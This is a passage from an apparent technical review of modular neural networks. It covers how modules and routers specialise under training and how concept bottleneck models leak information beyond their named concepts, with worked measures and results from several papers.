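Two later papers study whether clean divisions arise without anyone imposing them. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to networks of ReLUs, units that replace a negative sum with zero. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and once the pattern of active units is known, the rest of the computation is linear. The group could therefore search for a switched linear network that learned exactly as the ReLU network did.

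The main task gives the network an object and one of three contexts. Some of the object's properties hold in every context, and others in only one. No unit was specific to one context, although a designer might expect the network to develop a separate group of units for each. One group of units was active in all three contexts, and each of three other groups was active in two. Each group also produced some wrong outputs, which the other groups learned to cancel.

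This sharing speeds up learning because a group that serves several contexts has more data with a consistent pattern. The paper proves that the shared arrangement reduces the loss faster than any other available to the network. In tasks with four and five contexts, each group other than the common one was active in all but one context. Adding a second hidden layer did not lead to separate groups either. In these tasks, ordinary training moves away from the clean division that the earlier theory requires.

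*Make Haste Slowly* also includes a tiny task that a network can solve perfectly using either the XOR rule or a third number equal to +Δ or −Δ. The ReLU network behaved like whichever solution was faster to learn, relying on the third number when Δ was above roughly 0.82 and on XOR below that. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem also depends on a head start in learning, but in this task both solutions are always right in training, so they differ only in how quickly the network learns them.

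The starting weights also matter. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) analyses a linear network with two hidden units that learn the same task. A unit learns faster if its output weight is large compared with its input weights, and this imbalance stays constant during training. If the two units' imbalances differ enough, one unit finishes learning before the other has properly begun, and the slower unit stays almost inactive. The paper also tests variational autoencoders, which compress and then reconstruct their inputs. Raising the gain, a setting of the starting weights, made the representations less disentangled, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same.

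That paper uses "specialisation" more narrowly, to mean only that one unit processes a feature while the others stay inactive. The analysis does not determine whether a designer would want that feature, so a unit that responds only to grass would count as fully specialised.

The group's work on iterated learning is more relevant to the open problem of finding the reusable part automatically. In iterated learning, each network learns from the outputs of the one before it, much as children learn a language from their parents. *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning* reports that reusable structure takes several generations to emerge, and that the result can outperform a single network, even one whose training stops at the best possible moment. In a Wits University account, Jarvis says that learners remember and reuse the parts of a language that are easy to learn and forget the more unstructured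 ones. Iterated learning should therefore help to remove identifying features, because a network has to memorise each one separately. It is less promising against a feature like grass, which is easy to learn and would probably be passed from one generation to the next.

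## Do modules that are trained together take on separate jobs?

In the linear theory, Jarvis and colleagues decided by hand which module received which inputs. Most factorised networks leave at least part of this division to training. Researchers have studied how training divides the work mainly in small networks, where they know what each module should do and can check whether it does. In most of these experiments, joint training alone divided the work badly.

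### Routing and its two failures

For each input, a router sets the weights p₁ to p_M by which a modular system multiplies its modules' outputs. Soft routing gives every module some weight, while hard routing activates only one or a few. The router is usually a small network trained on the same final error as the modules.

Routing can fail through collapse, in which a few modules handle nearly everything and the others go unused, or through poor specialisation, in which every module is used but several contribute to each job. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) gives the usual explanation for collapse. If the router happens to select one module more often early on, that module receives more training and improves faster than the others, so the router selects it even more.

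Kirsch and colleagues measure the two failures with entropy, here the uncertainty about which module the router will choose. They calculate it for each input and for the router's average choice over a batch. With four modules, both values are 0 bits if every input goes to the same module, and both are 2 bits if the router spreads every input evenly over all four. The ideal is 0 bits for each input and 2 bits for the batch, because each input then goes to one module and all four get equal use.

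Their training method avoids collapse without a penalty for uneven use. For each example, it samples several choices of module and keeps the one that best predicts the label. It then updates the modules and the router many times before reconsidering the choices. In a toy problem, two kinds of input needed different linear transformations, and each of the two modules learned one of them. On a standard text dataset of 0.9 million words, a model that chose one of fifteen modules for each word predicted the next word better than one with three modules that were always active. Some of the fifteen modules specialised in numerals, the beginnings of sentences or the word "the".

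The method did less well on images, where it improved accuracy on the training pictures but not on new ones. Kirsch and colleagues found that the router had overfitted to specific features. A router can therefore pick up accidental patterns in the training data, just as a module can.

### Synthetic rules with a known division

Mittal and colleagues built tasks for which the right division is known. In the simplest, each example consists of two random numbers x₁ and x₂ and a rule c, which is drawn from R equally likely rules. The correct answer is

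y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

so each rule has its own pair of coefficients. The modular networks have exactly R modules, and perfect specialisation means one module per rule. Similar tasks suit networks that use attention or process sequences step by step.

The study compares a monolithic network with three types of modular network. In the first, called Modular, each module receives the numbers and the rule, then computes an answer and a confidence score that determines how much weight its answer gets. Modular-op is the same except that the weights depend only on the rule, not on the numbers. In GT-Modular (GT stands for ground truth), the designers fix the routing so that each rule always activates its own module.

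One of their measures of collapse depends on the least-used module. If p(m) is the share of the routing that module m receives over all the data, the measure is

C = 1 − R × min p(m)

which is 0 when all modules get equal use and 1 when at least one gets none. One of the measures of specialisation is

S = 1 − I(m; r) / log R

where I(m; r) is the mutual information between module and rule, or how much knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. It is 0 for perfect specialisation and 1 when the routing ignores the rule. Working out both measures for four rules and four modules shows why neither is enough alone:

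| Routing | Collapse C | Poor specialisation S |
|---|---|---|
| One module per rule | 0 | 0 |
| One module unused, one covering two rules | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes a quarter to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles everything | 1 | 1 |

Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules. The models with known routing performed best in most comparisons and learned faster. Those with learned routing usually beat the monolithic models, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic models did about as well and sometimes better. The models with learned routing showed collapse and poor specialisation, and both became worse as the number of rules grew.

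Giving the router only the rule reduced collapse, but specialisation improved only marginally and remained far from perfect. A shortage of data can't explain this, because every training step used fresh examples. Misleading input can't explain it either, because the router received only the rule. A perfect division was possible, but gradient descent did not find it. However, Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, so careful tuning might bring specialisation closer to perfect.

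They also tested the models on numbers with a wider spread and on sequences of different lengths. Known routing helped here too, especially when there were many rules. But these tests measure extrapolation, and the data contained no spurious correlation to remove.

### How separate do two modules have to be?

Modules can also work on the same example and exchange information. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave a pair of modules two pictures of handwritten digits. The network had to report one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if one was even and the other odd. In the basic design, each module receives one picture. It can then recognise its own digit and receive one bit from the other module indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

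Each module is a small recurrent network, which updates its state over several time steps. The experimenters control the fraction p of the possible connections between the modules that exist. The standard measure of structural separation for this network is

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which is 0 when every connection exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the modules become fully separate.

Three tests measure specialisation. Probing freezes the trained network and trains a new classifier to identify each digit from one module's state. Ablation silences a module and records how much worse the network becomes at identifying each digit. The third test keeps one digit fixed, varies the other and checks how similar the module's activity remains. Each result is rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect result is 1, and a module's score is the difference between its results for the two digits.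 Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 95% of the time and the other digit 60% of the time, where chance is 10%. The rescaled values are 0.944 and 0.556, so the specialisation score is about 0.39.

With 25 units in each module, specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4, where fewer than about 69 of the 625 possible connections between the modules exist in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an early version of the work, used modules of 100 units and partly different measures. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, which leaves about 1% of the possible connections between the modules.

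A few connections between the modules are therefore enough to mix their jobs, even though the modules need to share only one bit to do the task. The three measures of specialisation broadly agreed, so the result doesn't depend on one definition.

Modules specialise more when their resources are limited. When each module receives its own picture, specialisation depends mostly on the number of connections between the modules. Specialisation is much weaker when both modules receive both pictures. It then depends mostly on their size, and occurs only when they are so small that neither can recognise both digits by itself. A narrow layer before the output also increased specialisation. These results suggest that making modules larger can work against the division a designer wants, because a module with spare capacity can also learn the other module's job.

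Specialisation also depends on the data. Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, to imitate dependencies such as a horse being more likely than a car to have a green background. Strong dependence prevented specialisation, because knowing one digit already revealed a good deal about the other. Part of this effect may come from the measurement, since a probe trained on pairs that are usually equal can identify the second digit from a module that has recognised only the first. Spurious correlations create this kind of dependence, so modules are hardest to separate, or at least hardest to tell apart, in the data where designers most want them separate.

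Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single example, so a module that appears specialised at one moment may not be a few steps later. With many connections, specialisation fell as soon as the modules began to communicate, and kept falling if the pictures were noisy. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in it.

### A question about letters and digits

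Neural module networks specify more of the structure, because the words of each question determine which modules they assemble. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) tested them on SQOOP, a set of simple pictures, each with five letters or digits scattered over it. Every question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another. With 36 possible objects and four relations, there are 5,040 questions.

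In the hardest version, each object on the left of a question is paired with only one object on the right during training. A network might see questions beginning with A only when they end with B. This leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 new ones for testing. Bahdanau and colleagues describe the pairings as spurious dependencies that a model may adapt to. The model sees a million training examples, which include plenty of pictures but very few combinations of words.

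They compared two ways of connecting three modules. Write X and Y for the object words, R for the relation and f for a module that a word configures. A tree layout computes

f(R; f(X; image), f(Y; image))

and a chain computes

f(R; f(Y; f(X; image)))

In the tree, one module can find each object, and the last module can compare their positions without information about what the objects are. The tree made almost no errors, even in the hardest version. The chain did barely better than guessing on that version, although it did well when it was trained on all the questions.

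The difference in wiring probably explains this. In the tree, the module for B receives only the image, so its output can't depend on whether the question also mentions A. In the chain, it receives the output of the module for A, so the two can learn a response to the pair "A and B" that fails when B appears with C. When Bahdanau and colleagues connected the image directly to every module in the chain, the chain did much better, about as well as networks without a special structure.

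Two of those more general networks, FiLM and MAC, had error rates below 1% when trained on all the questions. In the hardest version of the task, FiLM's average error rate was 34.7% and MAC's was 13.7%. But 3 of the 15 MAC runs had error rates of about 0.5%. In these runs, one unit concentrated on the first object word and another on the second, so training sometimes produced a suitable division in a network that could have mixed the two words.

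### Learning the layout

The tree's success depended on people choosing both the layout and the word for each module. Bahdanau and colleagues next had the model learn whether to use the tree or the chain, starting from different probabilities of using the tree. The results below are for two kinds of module on the hardest version. The question word determines all of a Residual module's parameters, while Find modules share most of their parameters and use the word only to rescale some signals.

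| Module | Initial probability of tree | Final probability | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| Residual | 0.5 | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| Residual | 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.2% |
| Find | 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% |
| Find | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% |
| Find | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

Training mostly kept the layout it started with, unless both layouts were equally likely at the start. The researchers point out that an initial probability of 0.1 would be very lucky in a realistic task, where the number of possible layouts is huge. With 18 partners for each object instead of one, the same starting point led to error rates of 4.0% and 5.1%, so more varied data reduced errors even when training did not reliably find the tree layout.

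In another experiment, they fixed the tree but used training to set how strongly each word influenced each module. The average error rate was 27.2% with one partner for each object, 2.8% with two and 0.2% with eighteen. With two partners, nine of the ten runs were almost perfect, and the tenth had an error rate of 26%. One would expect this if good and bad assignments can give the same training error. When A always comes with B, a module that should respond to B can respond to A instead without increasing the training error, whereas with a second partner this would increase it.

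Modularity helped here because the layout was suitable, and varied data could partly replace the designer's knowledge. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) also tested pictures in which certain objects tended to appear together. Module networks with a tree layout again generalised better than MAC and FiLM, but according to the paper, they cannot be compared directly because the module networks received the best layout in advance.

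### Modules that do not match their names

Even with the right layout, a module may not do what its name suggests. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) checked the intermediate outputs of module networks on photographs and text. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network should find all the dogs, select the black ones and compare the two counts. In one example, the network correctly answered "false", but its "find" module had done part of the filtering and left out one of the dogs.

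In one task, a model judges whether a sentence describes a pair of photographs. The researchers marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples, then scored how closely the modules' actual outputs matched, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the best achievable score was 0.89. A basic module network judged 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable model without modules (71.7%). But its modules scored only 0.11, even though people had supplied the correct program for every sentence.

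One cause was a "count" module with direct access to the visual features. It could do the finding and filtering itself, so training put little pressure on the earlier modules to do them properly. Replacing it with a simpler counter that received only the selected boxes and their overlaps raised the score to 0.28. Another cause was that the language model encodes each word with its context. In "red car", the encoding of "car" also contains information about "red", so a module that should find all cars can find only the red ones. Subramanian and colleagues removed this context and trained the "find" and "filter" modules on labelled boxes from another dataset. With all three changes, the score rose to 0.47 and accuracy fell to 68.7%.

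The changes correspond to two remedies from the four-premise argument: restricting a module's input and giving it its own target. But models with more faithful modules didn't always generalise better. In three tests with longer or differently composed programs for photographs, they had no advantage, and the least faithful model tended to do best.

The result was different for questions about text. The researchers trained a model on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the intermediate outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3 out of 100. The supervision also gave the model extra information, so we can't credit the improvement to specialisation alone.

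### Competition and sparsity

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, try to produce specialisation by changing what training rewards. They divide a layer of an image classifier into groups of units and, for each picture, keep only the group with the strongest response active. Two added loss terms reward a confident choice of group for each picture and even use of the groups over a batch. Kirsch and colleagues measured these same two properties with entropy. The added terms do not use the class labels, although the classification loss still does.

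On pictures from 100 classes, a network with four groups had an accuracy of 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The mutual information between a picture's class and the most active group rose from 0.036 to 0.649, out of a possible 1.386. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. A conventional learned router performed similarly with four groups, but with sixteen its accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 56.8% for the new method.

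Mutual information shows which group is active, but not whether the group is necessary. To test this, Rossigneux and Haroun silenced each group and measured how much more accuracy fell on its own classes than on all others. The classifier has three hidden layers after the convolutional part. In the second, the difference was 11.0 percentage points. Silencing the same blocks of units in an ordinary network gave a difference of 10.6 points, so this test found almost no added specialisation in that layer, despite the large increase in mutual information. In the third layer, the difference was 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 for the ordinary network, which is better evidence that the groups had taken on separate jobs.

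Specialisation can also appear without predefined modules. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained one network on five related calculations, including a + b and ab. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many weights to zero. After training, they set each weight to zero in turn to see which calculations it affected. A subnetwork containing only the weights that mattered most to one calculation could still perform that calculation but did worse on the others.

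Their measure of specialisation rises as each weight's influence becomes concentrated on fewer calculations. In the deepest hidden layer, its median was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one, but the first layer remained only weakly specialised. The deepest layer is close to the outputs, which the designers had already divided by calculation. In the theoretical analysis, strongly correlated features also make the separation less stable. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's finding that dependent digits prevented specialisation, although the two studies used quite different networks and measures.

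A more direct approach penalises the information that groups of units share. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained on a memory task with two channels. Without the penalty, the networks developed units that responded to both channels, even though the channels were independent.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Large language models often use a related design called a mixture of experts. Some layers contain many modules, the experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each piece of text. This allows the model to have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Because the main purpose is efficiency, designers don't usually assign the experts jobs in advance.

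Results from small networks may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models. *Neural network task specialization via domain constraining* (2025) points out that these models usually divide individual layers or blocks instead of using fully isolated specialists, which changes how they learn. It also notes that load balancing, which protects against collapse by encouraging the router to use all the experts, can hinder specialisation. Suppose a layer has four experts and 70% of the training text is ordinary English prose. If each expert must receive a quarter of the text, at least three of them have to handle prose, whether or not that is a useful division.

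A module that handles a recognisable kind of text may still rely on a shortcut within that text. Kirsch and colleagues found a module for numerals in their small language model. This showed when the router used the module, but not which features of the surrounding words the module used to make its prediction.

### Would these measures detect a shortcut?

None of these experiments trains a factorised network on data where a feature is spuriously correlated with the label and then tests it on data where that correlation has changed. SQOOP comes closest, because its test separates two words that always occurred together in training. But those words are both parts of the input, and neither predicts whether the answer is yes or no. The results mainly concern whether modules divide the work, not whether they use the right evidence.

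With the cow and camel photographs, a router can score higher on specialisation by using the ground, a spurious cue, than by using the animal's shape. Suppose the router sends each photograph to one of two modules, and researchers measure specialisation by the mutual information between the animal and the module. A router that uses only the ground matches the animal 95% of the time and scores 0.71 bits out of 1, while one that uses only the animal's shape matches it 90% of the time and scores 0.53 bits.

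Repeating the measurement on a shifted test would not necessarily fix this. If the animals swapped backgrounds, the router that uses the ground would send 95% of the cows to the module that had mostly received camels. Its score would still be 0.71 bits, because mutual information is just as high when the assignment is consistently wrong. The accuracy of the final answers would reveal the problem.

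## Does a layer of named concepts keep other information out?

Subramanian and colleagues found that supervising the intermediate outputs made the modules' behavior match their names more closely. Concept bottleneck models use the same kind of supervision in a simpler design with two modules. A concept encoder takes the input, such as a photograph of a bird, and predicts concepts that people have named, such as "black wings" or "pointed beak". A label predictor receives only those predictions and produces the label, such as the bird's species.

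The design seems to protect against shortcuts, because a label predictor that receives no information about the background can't rely on it. It also lets a person correct a wrong concept and see the label change, which researchers call an intervention. Both benefits require that there be no leakage, which is information in a module's output beyond what that output is supposed to represent.

### Three ways to train the two modules

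Let g be the concept encoder and f the label predictor. For an input x with label y, let c stand for the concept values that people assigned. The concept error is L_c and the label error is L_y. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out the three usual ways to train the pair:

- Independent: choose g to minimise L_c(g(x), c), and f to minimise L_y(f(c), y).
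- Sequential: choose g to minimise L_c(g(x), c), then f to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint: choose g and f together to minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y).

Independent and sequential training both prevent the label error from affecting the encoder. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the concept values that people assigned and receives the encoder's output only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the label predictor learns from the encoder's predictions, which are usually probabilities.

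In joint training, the label error propagates back through the label predictor into the encoder, so training pushes the encoder to pass on any information that helps predict the label. The weight λ sets how much the concept error counts. If λ is zero, the result is an ordinary monolithic network.

The four-premise argument implies that joint training leaves a shortcut available to the encoder. Sequential training looks safer because the encoder learns only from its own targets, which is why earlier work recommended it.

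### How a probability carries more than yes or no

Return to the cows and camels, and suppose that the only concept is "has horns". Some of the cows have horns and none of the camels do. An encoder trained only on horns might produce these probabilities:

| Animal | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| With horns | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Without horns | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The ground affects the probabilities because horned animals mostly stood on grass in the training data, which makes grass weak evidence of horns. If we round each probability to yes or no, the encoder is right every time. But we can also tell from 0.73 that the animal is on sand. Four distinct values can carry two bits of information, which is twice the most a yes-or-no answer can carry.

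The label predictor can learn to use this extra information. Horns alone don't separate a hornless cow from a camel, but most hornless animals on grass are cows and most on sand are camels. A label predictor trained on these probabilities will predict "cow" when the horn probability is 0.30 and "camel" when it is 0.08. The model has then learned the ground shortcut through the horn concept, even though the label error never reached the encoder.

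### Odd and even digits from two irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested sequential training with concepts that should have been useless. They used handwritten digits from MNIST, with equal numbers of odd and even ones, and removed every four and five. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Neither concept was true of any picture, so a label predictor given the correct concept values could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

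The encoder was trained on the concepts alone and then frozen, and a label predictor was trained on the encoder's two output probabilities. The model classified 69% of new pictures correctly.

This happens because a detector's probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a higher probability than one that looks nothing like a four. Both outputs correlated with the main direction in which the pictures varied (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

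Meaningless concepts gave a similar result. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with random planes and used the side of each plane a picture fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a label predictor reached 92.4% accuracy when it received probabilities and 78.3% when it received yes-or-no values. A similar network that received the pixels reached 99%.

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude from the 78.3% that yes-or-no concepts can also carry more information than intended, but Parisini and colleagues treat models with yes-or-no concepts and independent training as free of leakage by definition. They disagree partly about what counts as leakage. Knowing which side of each of 100 planes a picture falls on gives some information about its shape, so this information belongs to the concepts themselves, whether or not anyone expected it.

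In these tests, the leaked information was about the shapes of the digits, which are legitimate evidence of whether a digit is odd or even. The experiments therefore show leakage rather than use of a shortcut. But nothing in the mechanism favours core features, so a spuriously correlated feature could leak in the same way.

### When a concept is missing

Another of their experiments used joint training and left out a concept that the task needed. Three independent quantities were each positive or negative, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. With only two of the three signs, the best possible accuracy is 75%, because the missing sign decides the label in half the cases and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

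AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network that received the two true signs had an AUC of 0.875, but a concept bottleneck model with only those two concepts reached 0.999. Its concept outputs also contained information about the missing sign, which each output predicted with an AUC of about 0.75.

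Adding a spare output with no assigned concept did not reliably capture the missing information or keep it out of the named outputs. The spare output's AUC for the missing sign averaged 0.4 and varied widely between runs, while the two named outputs still predicted that sign with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Even in a model with all three concepts, each output predicted the other two signs with an AUC above 0.6.

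Removing correlations between the outputs didn't keep other information out either. Concept whitening aligns chosen parts of a layer with named concepts and makes all the parts uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tried it on the digits 1 to 6, with "is a one" and "is a two" as the named concepts. In a run that passed the usual checks, a small network could identify a one, a two or a three from any single part of the layer with over 95% accuracy. Each part was a grid of numbers with room for several concepts, and uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

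### Measuring two kinds of leakage

Leaked information can concern the label or the other concepts. Parisini and colleagues measure both with mutual information, I, which they compare with the value for the true concepts. For concept i, with true value cᵢ and predicted value ĉᵢ, leakage about the label is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the entropy of the label, and CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. Leakage between concepts i and j, or interconcept leakage, is

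ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Subtracting the true values matters because real concepts are often related. A bird with black wings may well have a black tail too, and a good encoder should reproduce that relationship.

In the task with three signs, the true value of one sign predicts the label 75% of the time and supplies 0.19 bits of information about it, out of a possible 1. If the output for that sign predicted the label 95% of the time, it would supply 0.71 bits, so its CTL would be 0.71 − 0.19 = 0.52.

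Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This quantity is how much information all the predicted concepts together add about the label once all the true concepts are known. Comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts with one trained on both the true and predicted concepts gives an estimate of it. On synthetic data, the estimate generally fell as leakage was reduced, though it was sometimes slightly below zero, which is impossible for the true quantity.

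The two measures can disagree. If the true concepts fully determine the label, Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero even when every output mixes several concepts. It more directly measures whether outside information gets in. But a label predictor can depend on surplus detail in the outputs even when that detail adds no new information. Parisini and colleagues trained two models with a complete set of concepts on 3dshapes, a dataset of rendered objects. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the label, but when the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's label accuracy didn't change and the other's fell to about 33%.

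Parisini and colleagues compared their scores with this loss of accuracy on three synthetic datasets, each with weaker and stronger relations between concepts, and two real ones. The real datasets were CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes, and HAM10K, which has pictures of skin lesions with 18 attributes. The correlation with the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 on HAM10K to 0.84 on 3dshapes for CTL, and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. It was usually weaker for ICL.

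### What increases leakage

Weak concept supervision is one cause of leakage. Leakage fell as Parisini and colleagues raised λ, the strength of that supervision, but it levelled off above zero. Very high values of λ also made training unreliable. At λ = 10 and above, only three of five runs on a simple synthetic dataset reached a label accuracy of 90%.

Leakage also grows when the concept outputs can carry more information than the concepts need. On the same simple dataset, the researchers compared a model whose concept outputs were probabilities with one whose outputs were log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Both used λ = 5 and were about 99% accurate on concepts and labels. When the researchers supplied the true concepts, the probability model's label accuracy did not fall, but the log-odds model's fell by 30 percentage points.

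Concept embedding models represent each concept as a list of numbers. Parisini and colleagues report that, on the bird photographs, such models kept essentially the same accuracy when researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, which suggests that the named concepts contributed little. Stronger supervision made each list more informative about both its own concept and the others.

When the set of concepts is incomplete, leakage can make the model more accurate, as in the task with a missing sign. The researchers removed between a third and four fifths of the concepts from each of five datasets. This lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on the true concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, and strong concept supervision did not reliably prevent it.

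A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. If the label depends on combinations of concepts but the predictor can only add them up, training pushes the encoder to supply the combinations. Leakage was higher in seven of nine comparisons of this kind. Designers often choose a simple label predictor because people can read its weights, but this choice can make the concepts less reliable.

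Parisini and colleagues describe a possible example from medicine. A model estimates concepts such as tumour grade from a biopsy, then uses them to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode signs of spread in its output for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes this hidden information too, and the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to grade.

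### Concepts labelled by foundation models

Complete concept labels are expensive, so some systems get them from foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared these labels with expert labels on three datasets. The tasks were to detect a red pill in Shapes3d, which contains rendered objects, and to predict gender from 39 other attributes in CelebA, which contains celebrity faces. The third dataset was CUB.

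The machine labels varied greatly in quality. On CUB, the object detector Grounding DINO matched the experts well, with a precision of 0.97 (the share of its detections that were right) and a recall of 0.90 (the share of true cases it found). On CelebA, the best model had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On Shapes3d, CLIP, which matches pictures with text, had the highest precision, at only 0.32. Debole and colleagues suspect that synthetic pictures were too unlike CLIP's training data. They did not test larger models, which might do better.

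To measure leakage, they trained simple classifiers on growing subsets of the concepts, adding concepts in order from least to most correlated with the label. They counted any improvement from using predicted concepts instead of true ones as leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares models trained on expert labels with some of those trained on machine labels. Higher label and concept scores are better.

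| Dataset | Source of concept labels | Label score | Concept score | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Experts | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| CelebA | Experts | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Experts | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On Shapes3d and CelebA, models with poor concepts still predicted the label well, so the concept names explained little about how the models made their predictions. Wrong concepts can also yield right labels when the label predictor follows fixed rules. On CUB, where the machine labels were good, leakage was low. Low leakage isn't enough by itself, though. Another model on Shapes3d had leakage of only 0.06, but its label score was 0.52, close to random.

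The original evaluations of these systems used vocabularies of up to ten thousand machine-generated concepts and reported higher accuracy on the birds. Debole and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary lets through more information about the label, even if the concepts are meaningless. The experiment with random planes supports this.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to round each probability to yes or no. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the digit experiment without threes and fours. Label accuracy was 67.3% with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values, so rounding removed the advantage.

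Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about a concept, which is sometimes useful. In one artificial dataset, the concept was ambiguous for every example with one label and clear for every example with the other, so the label could be predicted from the encoder's uncertainty but not from the rounded value.

To keep the uncertainty without the leakage, Lockhart and colleagues made many yes-or-no predictions, switching off random units in the encoder each time. They gave the label predictor the average of these predictions. The table shows the label accuracy for each kind of concept value.

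| Task | Probabilities | Rounded values | Averaged votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, irrelevant concepts | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Artificial data, concept unrelated to label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Artificial data, ambiguity reveals label | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |

Averaging works because the votes are unanimous for inputs far from the boundary, so the average hides most differences in their distance from it. Inputs close to the boundary still get different averages. The method should therefore leak less than probabilities do, but these small tests can't establish that it never leaks.

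Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning to use information beyond the concepts, because the predictor receives only true concept values during training. This lowers accuracy considerably when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models on the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 attributes. The independent model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 additional unnamed channels.

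Unnamed channels preserve accuracy by carrying the missing information to the label predictor. They don't ensure that the named outputs stay free of other information, as the spare output in the three-sign task showed. The label predictor may also rely on the unnamed channels so heavily that the concepts hardly affect its predictions. Parisini and colleagues advise designers to train several classifiers on the true concepts before building anything. If none of the classifiers is accurate enough and no further concept labels are available, they consider the task unsuitable for this approach.

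Even the strictest combination, independent training with rounded values, doesn't guarantee that each concept output responds to the right feature. The horn encoder can still learn to detect grass, so its rounded output would partly depend on the ground. Espinosa Zarlenga cites earlier work that examined which image regions affect each prediction and found that accurate concept predictions can rely on features unrelated to the concept. A bottleneck therefore moves part of the problem from the final label to the concepts, and helps only if the concept labels are less spuriously correlated with the background than the final label is.

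### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Concept sets are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage loses accuracy and still can't fully explain the right answer. A partial explanation from an accurate model may be more useful.

The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let C be the true concepts, X the input, Y the label and R the part of the representation that interventions leave alone. Sufficiency requires

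I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

so R must hold everything in the input that helps to predict the label beyond the named concepts. Localisation requires each concept's own information about the label to be in the part that an intervention changes. Localisation is hard to train for directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the label error after setting all the concepts to their true values. The hope is that using the corrected values is simpler for the network than storing the same information elsewhere.

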